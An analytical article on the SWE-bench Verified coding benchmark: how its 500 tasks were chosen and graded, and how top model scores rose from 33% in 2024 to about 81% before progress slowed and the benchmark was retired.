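# The saturation of SWE-bench Verified, from GPT-4o's 33% to GPT-5.2's 80%

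## How SWE-bench Verified scores a model

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that compares AI models on a fixed set of 500 software engineering tasks. Each task comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and a model solves it by changing the project's code so that certain tests pass. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 with the researchers who had built the larger original, SWE-bench, the year before. The percentage of tasks a model solves soon became a standard figure in announcements of new models.

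When SWE-bench Verified was released, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks with the best scaffold (supporting program) that OpenAI tried. A year later the best score was about 75%. Then the gains shrank, and the record stood at 80.9% at the end of 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the score, citing faulty tests and leaked solutions. Later that year several models scored above 95%. Judging whether the models or the tasks caused the slowdown requires knowing what counts as solving a task.

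### One task from start to finish

Many open-source projects are hosted on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. A user who finds a bug can report it by opening an issue. A programmer with a fix submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, often with new tests. These are short programs that run the code and check the result. If the project's maintainers accept the change, they merge it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench from thousands of merged pull requests and the issues they resolved. They split each pull request in two. The part that fixes the program became the reference solution, called the gold patch, where a patch is a list of lines to add and remove. The part that changes the tests became the basis of the hidden tests. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood just before the fix, but not the gold patch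 or the hidden tests.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a clean example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Its `kernS` function reads a formula typed as text and tries to keep SymPy from rearranging it. SymPy normally turns 2*(x + y) into 2*x + 2*y, but `kernS` leaves it as typed. In the issue, a user reported a single problem, that `kernS` crashed on the formula (2*x)/(x-1) with an error saying the code had used the variable `kern` before giving it a value. The user included the three lines of code that triggered the crash.

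The cause is in SymPy's older source code. To protect a formula, `kernS` adds a space wherever an opening bracket comes right after a multiplication or minus sign. If the text then contains a space, the function generates a placeholder name, stores it in `kern` and replaces the spaces with it. The next line, which always runs, checks whether the placeholder occurs in the text. But (2*x)/(x-1) has no bracket right after a multiplication or minus sign, so the function adds no space and the check uses `kern` before it has been set.

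The fix is small. In SymPy's later code, the check runs only when there is a placeholder, and an extra branch sets its result to "false" otherwise. A model could move the check without adding that branch and still fix the crash, because the function already sets the result to "false" in its opening lines. Different patches can fix the same bug, so the benchmark runs tests instead of comparing a model's patch with the gold patch.

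A model cannot open files or run programs by itself, so it works inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and prompts and sets limits. In one run described by Anthropic, its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model wrote a script that reproduced the bug, edited the source code, ran the script again to check the fix, and submitted its work after 12 steps. Other tasks took it more than 100 turns, and on some it kept trying until it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

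Grading is mechanical. As Jimenez and colleagues set it up, the grading program takes a fresh copy of the old code, installs it, adds the hidden tests and then applies the model's patch. If the patch does not fit, the program tries to mend its formatting and applies it once more. Then it runs the tests, which fall into two groups:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is in place. They check that the fix works. For `kernS`, the new test asserts that the function, given the text (2*x)/(x-1), returns the expression 2*x/(x-1).
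- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the gold patch. They check that the fix has broken nothing. A model could stop the `kernS` crash by ripping out the placeholder trick altogether, and the function would then expand the very formulas it exists to leave alone. This second group is there to catch damage of that kind.

In the full SWE-bench, the median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. A model solves a task only if its patch passes every test. A missing test result counts as a failure, and a patch that cannot be applied scores zero. There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one old test also scores zero. The final score is the percentage of tasks solved, so each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified is worth 0.2 percentage points.

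No person reads the patch. Brand and Denain (2025) note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the grading program runs only the test files that the original pull request touched, so a patch can break something elsewhere in the project and still count as a success. The method can also fail a good patch, which worried OpenAI more in 2024.

### How OpenAI chose the 500 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues built the parent benchmark, SWE-bench, with a largely automatic pipeline. They collected 93,139 pull requests from the 12 projects and kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and dropped every candidate that would not install or that had no test going from fail to pass. They also dropped tasks whose tests stopped on the old code because a name was missing, since a model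 can't know what a programmer will call a new function. These filters left 2,294 tasks.

None of these filters checked whether the issue gave enough information to pass the tests. OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. A user noticed that one of its text-processing tools, `TfidfVectorizer`, accepts a setting named `copy` but ignores it, and asked, in effect, whether this was a mistake. A programmer could reasonably make the setting work or delete it, but the actual pull request kept it and added a deprecation warning. The hidden test checks the wording of that warning, which begins "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22" and goes on to name the version that will remove the setting. The wording came out of a discussion in the pull request, which the model never sees, so a model could fully understand the fault and still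 fail the test.

To remove such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 software developers with Python experience. Its engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully, and every developer had to pass a trial based on them. The developers then reviewed 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the 2,294. They rated each task from 0 (no problem) to 3 on whether the issue was clear enough to act on and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or more on either question meant that the task was unfit. The developers could also flag any other serious fault, and they estimated how long the fix would take.

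Three developers labelled each task separately, and OpenAI kept the most severe label, so one serious flag was enough to remove a task. The `kernS` task got a 0 on both questions.

By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had an unclear issue and 61.1% had tests that might reject correct solutions. Many tasks had both problems. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the reviewed tasks for these or other faults, leaving roughly 540. It kept as many as possible of those that would take more than an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500.

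The screening made the benchmark easier partly by removing hard tasks. Fixes that take under an hour made up 77.8% of the original set and make up more than 90% of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI also compared scores within each band of difficulty, which would have stayed the same if the screening had only replaced hard tasks with easy ones. Those scores rose, which fits OpenAI's explanation that many of the discarded tasks had been close to impossible. The evidence is clearest for the two easiest bands and thin for the long tasks, because there are few of them.

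OpenAI conceded that the rule probably removed many sound tasks, but preferred that to keeping bad ones. The rule cannot catch a flaw that all three developers miss, and the developers were not always experts in the project they were judging, though they had time to get to know it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit that found some flaws had been missed.

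### What the 500 tasks contain

Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, a framework for building websites, so a model's score depends heavily on how well it does on that project. Django, SymPy, Sphinx, Matplotlib and scikit-learn make up over 80% of the tasks, and the five smallest projects about 8%. An Amazon analysis cited by Brand and Denain classed 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as tidying of existing code. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and some go back about 12 years.

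This code and its fixes are all public, so a model may have seen both in training, which is called contamination. OpenAI later found signs of contamination in every leading model it tested.

The tasks fall into four bands based on the time estimates from the screening. The task counts below come from *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page by Vals AI, which tests models independently. The line counts are Brand and Denain's averages for the gold patches.

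| Estimated time for an engineer | Tasks | Share of the benchmark | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 38.8% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 52.2% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 8.4% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 0.6% | not given |

(OpenAI's own post counts 196 tasks in the easiest band, a difference too small to matter.)

The first two bands contain 455 tasks, or 91% of the total, so a model could in principle score 91% without solving any task longer than an hour. A result for the longest band alone means very little, because the band has only three tasks and the score can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

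The estimates may be too low. They assume the engineer can work out the solution, but OpenAI expected a typical engineer to fail some of the tasks. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had engineers fix six of the tasks. Four were in the "under 15 minutes" band, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are too few to correct the whole scale, and it is unclear how well the engineers knew the code. Still, "under 15 minutes" is best read as a label for small repairs. The bands are more reliable as a ranking, because the gold patches get longer from each band to the next.

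### What a published percentage depends on

AI developers publish scores for their own models, usually at launch, each running the benchmark in its own way. Three other groups have published scores for many models. The SWE-bench team keeps a leaderboard open to any system, and another in which every model runs in the same plain scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and published Brand and Denain's report, runs the benchmark with its own tools. Vals AI also ran nearly every model in mini-SWE-agent, until it retired the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separated the best models from one another. The same model can get quite different scores from these groups, and most of the reasons are unrelated to the model.

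The largest is the scaffold. Mini-SWE-agent gives a model one tool, bash, a command line on which it types instructions to the computer. Richer scaffolds add more. SWE-agent, an older one, shows a file 100 lines at a time and checks the model's edits for errors. Brand and Denain collected some examples of the difference this makes:

- GPT-4o scored 23% with SWE-agent and 33.2% with another scaffold, Agentless.
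- Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 62.3% to 70.2% with a scaffold made for the purpose.
- DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% in Brand and Denain's own runs, against the 57.6% that DeepSeek reported with Agentless.

Researchers found that some models often failed to call their tools, and a task then counted as failed whether or not the model had identified the bug. They concluded that the score reflects the scaffold as much as the model.

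Models sometimes score higher with a simpler scaffold. Vals AI measured Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6% with the bare mini-SWE-agent scaffold and 85.8% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% with OpenAI's Codex. In both comparisons, the mini-SWE-agent runs took longer and cost at least twice as much per task, so some of the gap may come from the extra work rather than the scaffold.

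Smaller settings also affect scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists its settings: the wording of the prompt, the tools, and a cap on how much text a model may read and write. Epoch AI tells the model to leave the project's tests alone, because otherwise it might rename something throughout the code, including the tests, and then fail hidden tests that use the old name. It also cuts off internet access and deletes the project's later history from the model's copy, since that history contains the human fix. In February 2026 Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold, environments and text limits and reran key models. Their scores rose significantly, though the models had not changed. The SWE-bench team warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable.

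Testers sometimes leave out tasks that need an internet connection or outdated software, because these do not run reliably on every machine. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet before it got all 500 to work for later models. The omissions usually have little effect on the score. Epoch AI calculated that leaving out its 16 tasks would move the score of GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, from 59.9% to 59.8%. The difference could reach 3.2 points if a model failed all 16 and solved everything else, but that is unlikely, since models had already solved 11 of the 16, each in at least one earlier run. Still, when two models are a point apart, it is worth checking how many tasks each was tested on.

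Finally, a score depends on how many attempts the model gets. With pass@1, it gets one try at each task. With pass@3, it gets three, and the task counts as solved if any of them passes the hidden tests, which programmers don't have when choosing between patches. With best-of-several, the scaffold produces several patches, picks the one that looks best without seeing the hidden tests, and submits only that. This is a fair way to use a model, but it costs more and raises the score. Brand and Denain prefer a single attempt because it is closer to what users of coding tools experience. Averaging several complete runs makes a score less variable without raising it. The record of 80.9% must come from such an average or from a shortened task list, because one run over 500 tasks can only give a multiple of 0.2%.

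Claude Sonnet 4.5's score varies by 12 points depending on how the model is run. Vals AI measured it at 70.0% in the bare scaffold. *Claude Sonnet 5*, a page by Verdent, which sells a coding agent, reports 76.1% for Sonnet 4.5 inside Verdent's product and quotes Anthropic's own figure of 77.2%. Verdent's figure rose to 81.2% with three tries per task, and Anthropic's rose to 82.0% with extra computing power spent in parallel. The 12-point range is twice the gain the whole field made, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months before OpenAI abandoned the benchmark.

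Verdent's two figures also show that most of its failures fell on the same tasks every time. If every attempt had an independent 76.1% chance of solving each task, three attempts would solve 98.6% of the tasks, but they solved 81.2%. A single attempt missed about 120 of the 500 tasks, and about 94 were still unsolved after three, so bad luck explains only a small part of the failures.

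## From 33.2% to 74.9%: August 2024 to August 2025

In the first year of SWE-bench Verified, the best score that a developer reported for a new model more than doubled. The table lists the main record and near-record scores from that year. Later models have passed all of them.

| Date | Model | Score | Scaffold | Tasks | Picked from several attempts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 33.2% | Agentless | 500 | Yes |
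| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated (Anthropic) | 49.0% | Bash and a file editor | 500 | No |
| December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | 48.9% | Not stated | Probably 477 | Not stated |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 62.3% | Bash, file editor and planning tool | 500 | No |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 70.3% | The same, run several times per task | 489 | Yes |
| April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 69.1% | Unnamed, not custom-built for o3 | 477 | Not stated |
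| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 72.5% | Bash and a file editor | 500 | No |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 72.7% | Bash and a file editor | 500 | No |
| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.5% | Bash and a file editor | 500 | No |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 74.9% | Unnamed, with a prompt to check solutions thoroughly | 477 | Not stated |

The scores come from the developers themselves, except the one for o1, which Towards AI, an online publication, listed in February 2025.

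The low starting point of 33.2% makes the rise look a little steeper than it was. The 33.2% was OpenAI's best score with GPT-4o, running each scaffold once. On the original SWE-bench, GPT-4o with Agentless scored 16% when the leading systems had reached 20%, so stronger systems probably already existed. By October 2024 the record on SWE-bench Verified was 45%, and Anthropic beat it by four points with the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

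OpenAI also reported a high score for o3 well before releasing it. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, Towards AI compared it with a reported 71.7% for o3. The version OpenAI released in April scored 69.1%. If the earlier figure counts, the best score was within 3.2 points of GPT-5's after six months, and progress was fairly slow in the second half of the "fast year".

Anthropic's single-attempt scores suggest a later slowdown that still began before GPT-5. They rose by 13.3 points in the four months to February 2025 and by 10.4 in the three months to May, more than three points a month in both periods, but by only 1.8 in the two and a half months to August. That last step is weak evidence by itself, because Opus 4.1 was a minor update. Anthropic said in *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) that it planned "substantially larger improvements" within weeks.

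In June 2025 Brand and Denain looked at the top five systems on the SWE-bench leaderboard and found 85 tasks that none of them had solved. At least one system had solved each of the other 415, or 83% of the benchmark. Brand and Denain then read 40 of the hardest tasks and judged 14 faulty, using strict criteria. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty, which would leave a good model plenty of room to improve beyond 75%.

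### Better models in nearly the same scaffold

Both models and scaffolds improved during the year, so the rising record score does not show which mattered more. Anthropic's scores help separate the two effects, because the company kept its scaffold almost unchanged.

In October 2024 Anthropic gave the model a prompt, a bash command line and a tool for viewing and editing files. The prompt suggested an approach, but the model chose each step itself. To edit a file, the model supplied the old text and its replacement. The tool made the change only if the old text occurred exactly once in the file, and otherwise returned an error so that the model could try again. Anthropic had tried several ways of editing and found this one the most reliable. Anthropic also made the tool require full file paths, because models sometimes lost track of which folder they were in.

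For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic added a planning tool that let the model write down its thoughts as it worked. *Introducing Claude 4* says that the company dropped this tool for the Claude 4 models and went back to two tools. Opus 4.1 used the same two.

Anthropic also ran some of its earlier models in the October scaffold. Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* reports 33.4% for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 49.0% for the October version. Anthropic's best single-attempt scores then rose to 62.3%, 72.7% and 74.5%. This series starts and ends within half a percentage point of the overall record, so better models could have produced nearly the whole rise without better scaffolds.

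How the models improved is less clear. Comparing attempts, Anthropic's staff saw the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct itself more often than older models and try several different solutions where an older model kept making the same mistake. Self-correction matters on this benchmark because a model can run its own checks before submitting. But contamination may also have grown, and scores alone don't distinguish skill from memorization.

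### Longer reasoning and practice with tools

One possible explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens the behaviour that led to good results. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* describes training o1's successors this way on a large scale. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025) adds that OpenAI used about ten times as much computing power for o3 as before, both in this training and in the model's reasoning at the time of use, and still saw clear gains.

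The best evidence that reasoning helped is a comparison between o3 and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in the same week. Unlike o3, GPT-4.1 does not reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports scores of 54.6% for GPT-4.1 and 69.1% for o3 on the same 477 tasks. The two models differ in other ways too, but the 14.5-point gap is large.

Reasoning alone did not put a model ahead. The reasoning models o1 and o3-mini scored 48.9% and 49.3%, about the same as the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning mode. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an extended thinking mode, but Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) reports its score of 62.3% without it. The scores for Claude 4 and Opus 4.1 also came from runs without it. For those models, Anthropic published the higher of the results with and without extended thinking, which suggests that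 thinking longer before each step did not raise their scores.

These models still did a lot of work per task. Many of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's successful runs took hundreds of turns. A model that edits a file, runs a test and reads the error gets information it could not get by thinking alone. Skill at working through such steps may explain why Anthropic's models did so well without a separate reasoning stage.

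Training with tools is a natural way to build that skill, and OpenAI added it between o3-mini and o4-mini. OpenAI says it used reinforcement learning to teach o3 and o4-mini how and when to use tools. It reports scores of 49.3% for o3-mini and 68.1% for o4-mini, both small reasoning models. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of training with tools, because OpenAI improved other parts of the training as well. But the 18.8-point gain is hard to attribute to the invention of reasoning models, since o3-mini was already one.

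Developers also trained more on practical programming. Anthropic said it had "optimized somewhat less for math and computer science competition problems" in its reasoning models and shifted its focus to the work that businesses do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results fit that description. According to Towards AI, it was well ahead of o1 and o3-mini on SWE-bench Verified but behind the leading reasoning models in mathematics. A general gain in intelligence would probably have improved both its coding and its mathematics.

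A cleaner comparison became possible in September 2025, just after this period, when OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained further on software engineering, including debugging, adding features and reorganising large bodies of code. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* reports that it scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified, against 72.8% for GPT-5. On OpenAI's own test of reorganising code, the score rose from 33.9% to 51.3%. The extra training therefore added 17.4 points on large changes and 1.7 on SWE-bench Verified, where most fixes are small and GPT-5 already solved most of the problems.

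More reasoning does not explain GPT-5's lead over o3 either. OpenAI found that, with both models at high effort, GPT-5 scored 5.8 points higher than o3 while producing 22% less text and making 45% fewer tool calls. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 on real coding tasks with the help of early testers.

Neither company has published a comparison of two copies of a model that differ only in their reasoning training or only in their practice with tools. Without that comparison, the public scores support both causes but don't show how much each contributed.

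### How much a better scaffold added

The choice of scaffold greatly affected older models' scores. OpenAI noted that on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller, easier subset of the original benchmark, GPT-4's score ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. The lowest score came from an early design that retrieved relevant text and gave it to the model.

The table compares four models on SWE-bench Verified, each with a simpler and a more elaborate scaffold. Brand and Denain collected the GPT-4o figures, and the rest are from Anthropic.

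| Model | Plainer scaffold | More elaborate scaffold | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23% (SWE-agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) | 10.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 489 tasks | 63.7% (one attempt) | 70.3% (best of several) | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% (one attempt) | 79.4% (best of several) | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% (one attempt) | 80.2% (best of several) | 7.5 |

Agentless helped GPT-4o by fixing the order of the work. With SWE-agent, the model decides what to do next. Agentless prompts it to pick out the files that are probably relevant, then narrow down where to edit, then write the code. According to Anthropic, the method can generate 40 candidate patches and discard those that break the project's existing tests. The 10.2 points therefore reflect both closer guidance and extra attempts, and the two scores aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

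Anthropic's more elaborate scaffold let the model work as before but ran it several times on each task. The scaffold discarded any patch that broke the project's existing tests, used a separate scoring model to rank the rest, and submitted the top one.

Running Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than once per task and choosing among the attempts raised its score by 6.6 points, from 63.7% to 70.3%, on the 489 tasks that ran properly on Anthropic's machines. On the other eleven, even the gold patch failed. People often give the gain as roughly eight points, from 62.3% to about 70%, but the 62.3% counts those eleven tasks as failures, while the 70.3% leaves them out. Dropping them accounts for the extra 1.4 points.

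For the Claude 4 models, choosing among several attempts removed about a quarter of the failures. The models could already write passing patches for those tasks, but not on every attempt. Sonnet 4 reached 80.2% this way in May 2025, about half a year before single-attempt scores reached that level.

Outside developers also got more from Anthropic's models than Anthropic did with its simple tools. In December 2024, the open-source scaffold OpenHands was third on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard using the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Anthropic's own entry with the same model was ninth, according to *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024). The developers of the two higher-ranked systems had published little or nothing about how they worked. A few months later Augment Code, which sells programming tools, scored 65.4%, 3.1 points above Anthropic's single-attempt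 score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It used that model to write the patches and OpenAI's o1 to combine the results, according to *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1*.

Some models also depend on their settings more than others. When OpenAI let its models work with up to 256,000 tokens of text at once (a token is a word or part of a word), o4-mini's score rose by about three points and o3's by less than one. GPT-5's prompt to check its solutions thoroughly did not improve o3's score.

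In the comparisons above, a more elaborate scaffold added roughly 7 to 10 points, while Anthropic's models gained about 41 points over the year in a scaffold that hardly changed. Scaffolding therefore doesn't explain the year's rise. If anything, the leading single-attempt systems needed less elaborate scaffolds as the year went on, because the models could plan and check more of the work themselves. Brand and Denain's view that the scaffold matters as much as the model is still a fair warning to anyone comparing two systems released in the same month.

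### The 23 tasks missing from GPT-5's score

OpenAI announced GPT-5's 74.9% two days after Anthropic announced 74.5% for Opus 4.1. The 0.4-point lead is not a like-for-like comparison, because Anthropic used all 500 tasks and OpenAI used 477. OpenAI said that the solutions to the other 23 did not reliably pass on its machines, and it listed those tasks by name. Anthropic had pointed out in May that OpenAI's scores covered fewer tasks.

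The range of possible full scores is easy to work out. A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks means about 357 solved. If GPT-5 had failed all of the missing 23, its score on the full benchmark would have been

0.749 × 477 ÷ 500 ≈ 71.5%.

If GPT-5 had solved them all, its score would have been about 76.1%. The lower figure, a worst case, would have put it behind both Claude 4 models that Anthropic released in May.

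OpenAI said in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), published that September, that it had fixed the problem and would now report on all 500 tasks. GPT-5 scored 72.8% on the full set, a figure that OpenAI repeated in November in *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025). That is 364 tasks, about seven more than in August. If GPT-5 did as well as before on the original 477 tasks, it solved only about 30% of the 23 added tasks, compared with 75% of the original ones.

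Some of the 2.1-point drop could come from a change in the setup, and OpenAI did not say whether the September run used the same prompt and tools as the August one. Even so, the effect is much bigger than the 0.1 points Epoch AI calculated for GPT-5 mini when it left out a different set of 16 tasks.

The 23 missing tasks were unrepresentative of the benchmark. Seven come from Matplotlib, a charting library, and only two from Django, which supplies nearly half of the benchmark. In 2024, Anthropic had found some Matplotlib tasks especially hard to debug because its scaffold didn't let the model view the image files. If OpenAI's setup had the same limitation, that might help explain a low score on the missing tasks.

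There is no sign that OpenAI left out tasks because its model had failed them. The problems seem to have come mostly from each company's own machines, since only four of the 23 tasks OpenAI left out are also among the 11 that Anthropic couldn't run. Leaving out tasks can still raise a score, even when that isn't the purpose.

On all 500 tasks, then, the best single-attempt score in August 2025 was Opus 4.1's 74.5%, and GPT-5 was level with Claude Sonnet 4, released three months earlier. o3's 69.1% also leaves out some tasks. If o3 had failed all of them, its score would fall to 65.9% and its lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet's single attempt would shrink from 6.8 points to 3.6.

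The difference matters most to anyone who takes 74.9% as the start of the slowdown. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.1, scored 76.3% on all 500 tasks in November 2025, 3.5 points above GPT-5's 72.8% on the same tasks. Comparing it with 74.9% instead gives a gain of only 1.4 points in three months, which makes progress seem to have nearly stopped.

The correction makes little difference to the gain in the highest score across all companies. Measured from Opus 4.1's 74.5% instead of 74.9%, that score rose 6.4 points rather than 6.0, to 80.9% by the end of 2025. Progress had still slowed sharply from the year before, though OpenAI's slowdown was milder than its launch figure made it look.

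## From 76.3% to 80%: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and their rivals

OpenAI's score rose from 76.3% with GPT-5.1 in November 2025 to 80.0% with GPT-5.2 in December, but an Anthropic model had a higher score both times. The table lists the main scores that developers reported in the six months after August 2025, with Opus 4.1 as the starting point.

| Date | Model | Score | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.5% | Best single-attempt score on all 500 tasks at the time |
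| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 77.2% | Average of ten runs |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 82.0% | Picked from several attempts per task |
| 13 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking (OpenAI) | 76.3% | "High" reasoning effort |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 80.9% | Average of five runs |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) | 80.0% | "Extra high" reasoning effort |
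| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 80.8% | A second published figure is 81.4% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 80% to 81% | |
| February 2026 | MiniMax M2.5 (MiniMax, a Chinese company) | 80% to 81% | |

Google also released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Vals AI measured it at 76.4%, level with Opus 4.5 in the same test.

### Why GPT-5.2 never held the record

Sonnet 4.5 took the lead with 77.2% six weeks before GPT-5.1 came out. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* describes the same two tools as before, but with a new prompt instruction to use them as much as possible, "ideally more than 100 times", and to write its own tests before trying to fix the problem. Some of the 2.7-point gain over Opus 4.1 may therefore come from the prompt. The score rose to 78.2% when the model could work with up to a million tokens at once, but Anthropic kept the lower score as its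 main figure because the million-token setting had been involved in recent technical faults.

Opus 4.5 then raised the record by 3.7 points to 80.9%, according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days later and scored 80%, 0.9 points lower. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) calls this score "our new high", meaning OpenAI's own best, and leaves it out of the charts. OpenAI gave more prominence to SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark on which GPT-5.2 set a record.

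OpenAI ran each model at its highest available reasoning effort, which was "high" for GPT-5.1 and a new level above "high" for GPT-5.2. Part of the gain from 76.3% to 80.0% may therefore come from longer reasoning. OpenAI did not publish a score for GPT-5.2 at "high".

The February models scored just below or just above the record. Anhaia's *Claude Opus 4.6 Hit 80.84% on SWE-bench. What That Hides* gives Anthropic's launch figure of 80.84% for Opus 4.6, 0.06 points below Opus 4.5's 80.9%. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* lists 81.42% for Opus 4.6, about three more tasks solved, probably from a run with different settings. On either figure, the best single-attempt score had barely changed in ten weeks.

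Sonnet 4.5's 82.0% was higher than all of these, but Anthropic got it by choosing among several attempts per task. Sonnet 4 had reached 80.2% that way in May 2025, so this score rose only 1.8 points in four months, while the single-attempt score rose 4.5. The newer model had become better at solving on the first try the tasks that the older one solved only on some tries, but it improved less on tasks that the older one failed every time.

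### How much progress slowed

The simplest measure of pace is points gained per month. From August 2024 to August 2025 the best score on all 500 tasks rose from 33.2% to 74.5%, or 41.3 points in twelve months. Over the next six months it rose 6.4 points, to 80.9%. (Counting Opus 4.6 at 81.4% would add half a point.)

41.3 ÷ 12 ≈ 3.4 points per month

6.4 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.1 points per month

By this measure, progress slowed to about a third of its earlier rate. But percentage points understate improvement near the top of the scale. Going from 40% to 50% eliminates a sixth of a model's failures, while going from 85% to 95% eliminates two thirds. Gains in points have to shrink as a score nears 100%, even if the models improve as steadily as before.

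Statisticians often allow for this by converting a score p into log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). The fraction p/(1−p) is the number of tasks solved for each task failed, and equal steps in log-odds multiply that number by equal amounts. The three scores become:

- August 2024: ln(0.332/0.668) ≈ −0.70
- August 2025: ln(0.745/0.255) ≈ 1.07
- February 2026: ln(0.809/0.191) ≈ 1.44

The log-odds rose by 1.77 in the first twelve months (about 0.148 per month) and by 0.37 in the next six (about 0.062 per month). Progress still slowed, but by a factor of 2.4 rather than 3.2. If the log-odds had kept rising at the earlier pace, the best score in February 2026 would have been about 88%.

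The result depends a good deal on where the two periods start and end:

| How the calculation is done | Slowdown in log-odds per month |
|---|---|
| As above | 2.4 times |
| First period starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 49.0% in October 2024 | 1.9 times |
| Second period stops on 24 November 2025, the day of the record | 1.4 times |
| Both changes together | 1.2 times |

There is a good case for starting in October, because GPT-4o's 33.2% was probably below what the best systems could already do. Stopping on the day of a record is harder to defend, because it counts the time that led up to the jump but leaves out the ten weeks without progress that followed. Still, the table shows that the slowdown was sudden. Anthropic's models kept improving at a fairly good pace until late November, and then the record barely rose.

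Log-odds would also be misleading if the achievable score were limited, because the formula assumes that a perfect model could reach 100%. Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, which implies a ceiling of 90% to 95% if no model could ever pass a faulty task. With a ceiling of 90%, the formula becomes ln(p/(0.9−p)) and the slowdown falls from 2.4 to 1.7 times, so faulty tasks on that scale would explain only part of it. The true ceiling must be higher than 90%, because later models scored well above that.

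OpenAI's progress didn't slow down. From o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5 in August, OpenAI's score rose 5.8 points on the 477 tasks it then used, or about 1.6 points per month. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, it rose 7.2 points on all 500 tasks, or about 1.7 per month. The later period's lead is slightly larger when measured in log-odds. The extra reasoning effort may have helped. OpenAI was also partly catching up, having trailed Anthropic on the full set since May.

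Measuring progress per release can exaggerate a slowdown if releases become more frequent. In Keenable's timeline, Anthropic's scores rose by 9 to 16 points per release in an early phase and by 0.5 to 3.7 points in a later one. But the time between releases also fell, from four months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's October update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to eight weeks between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

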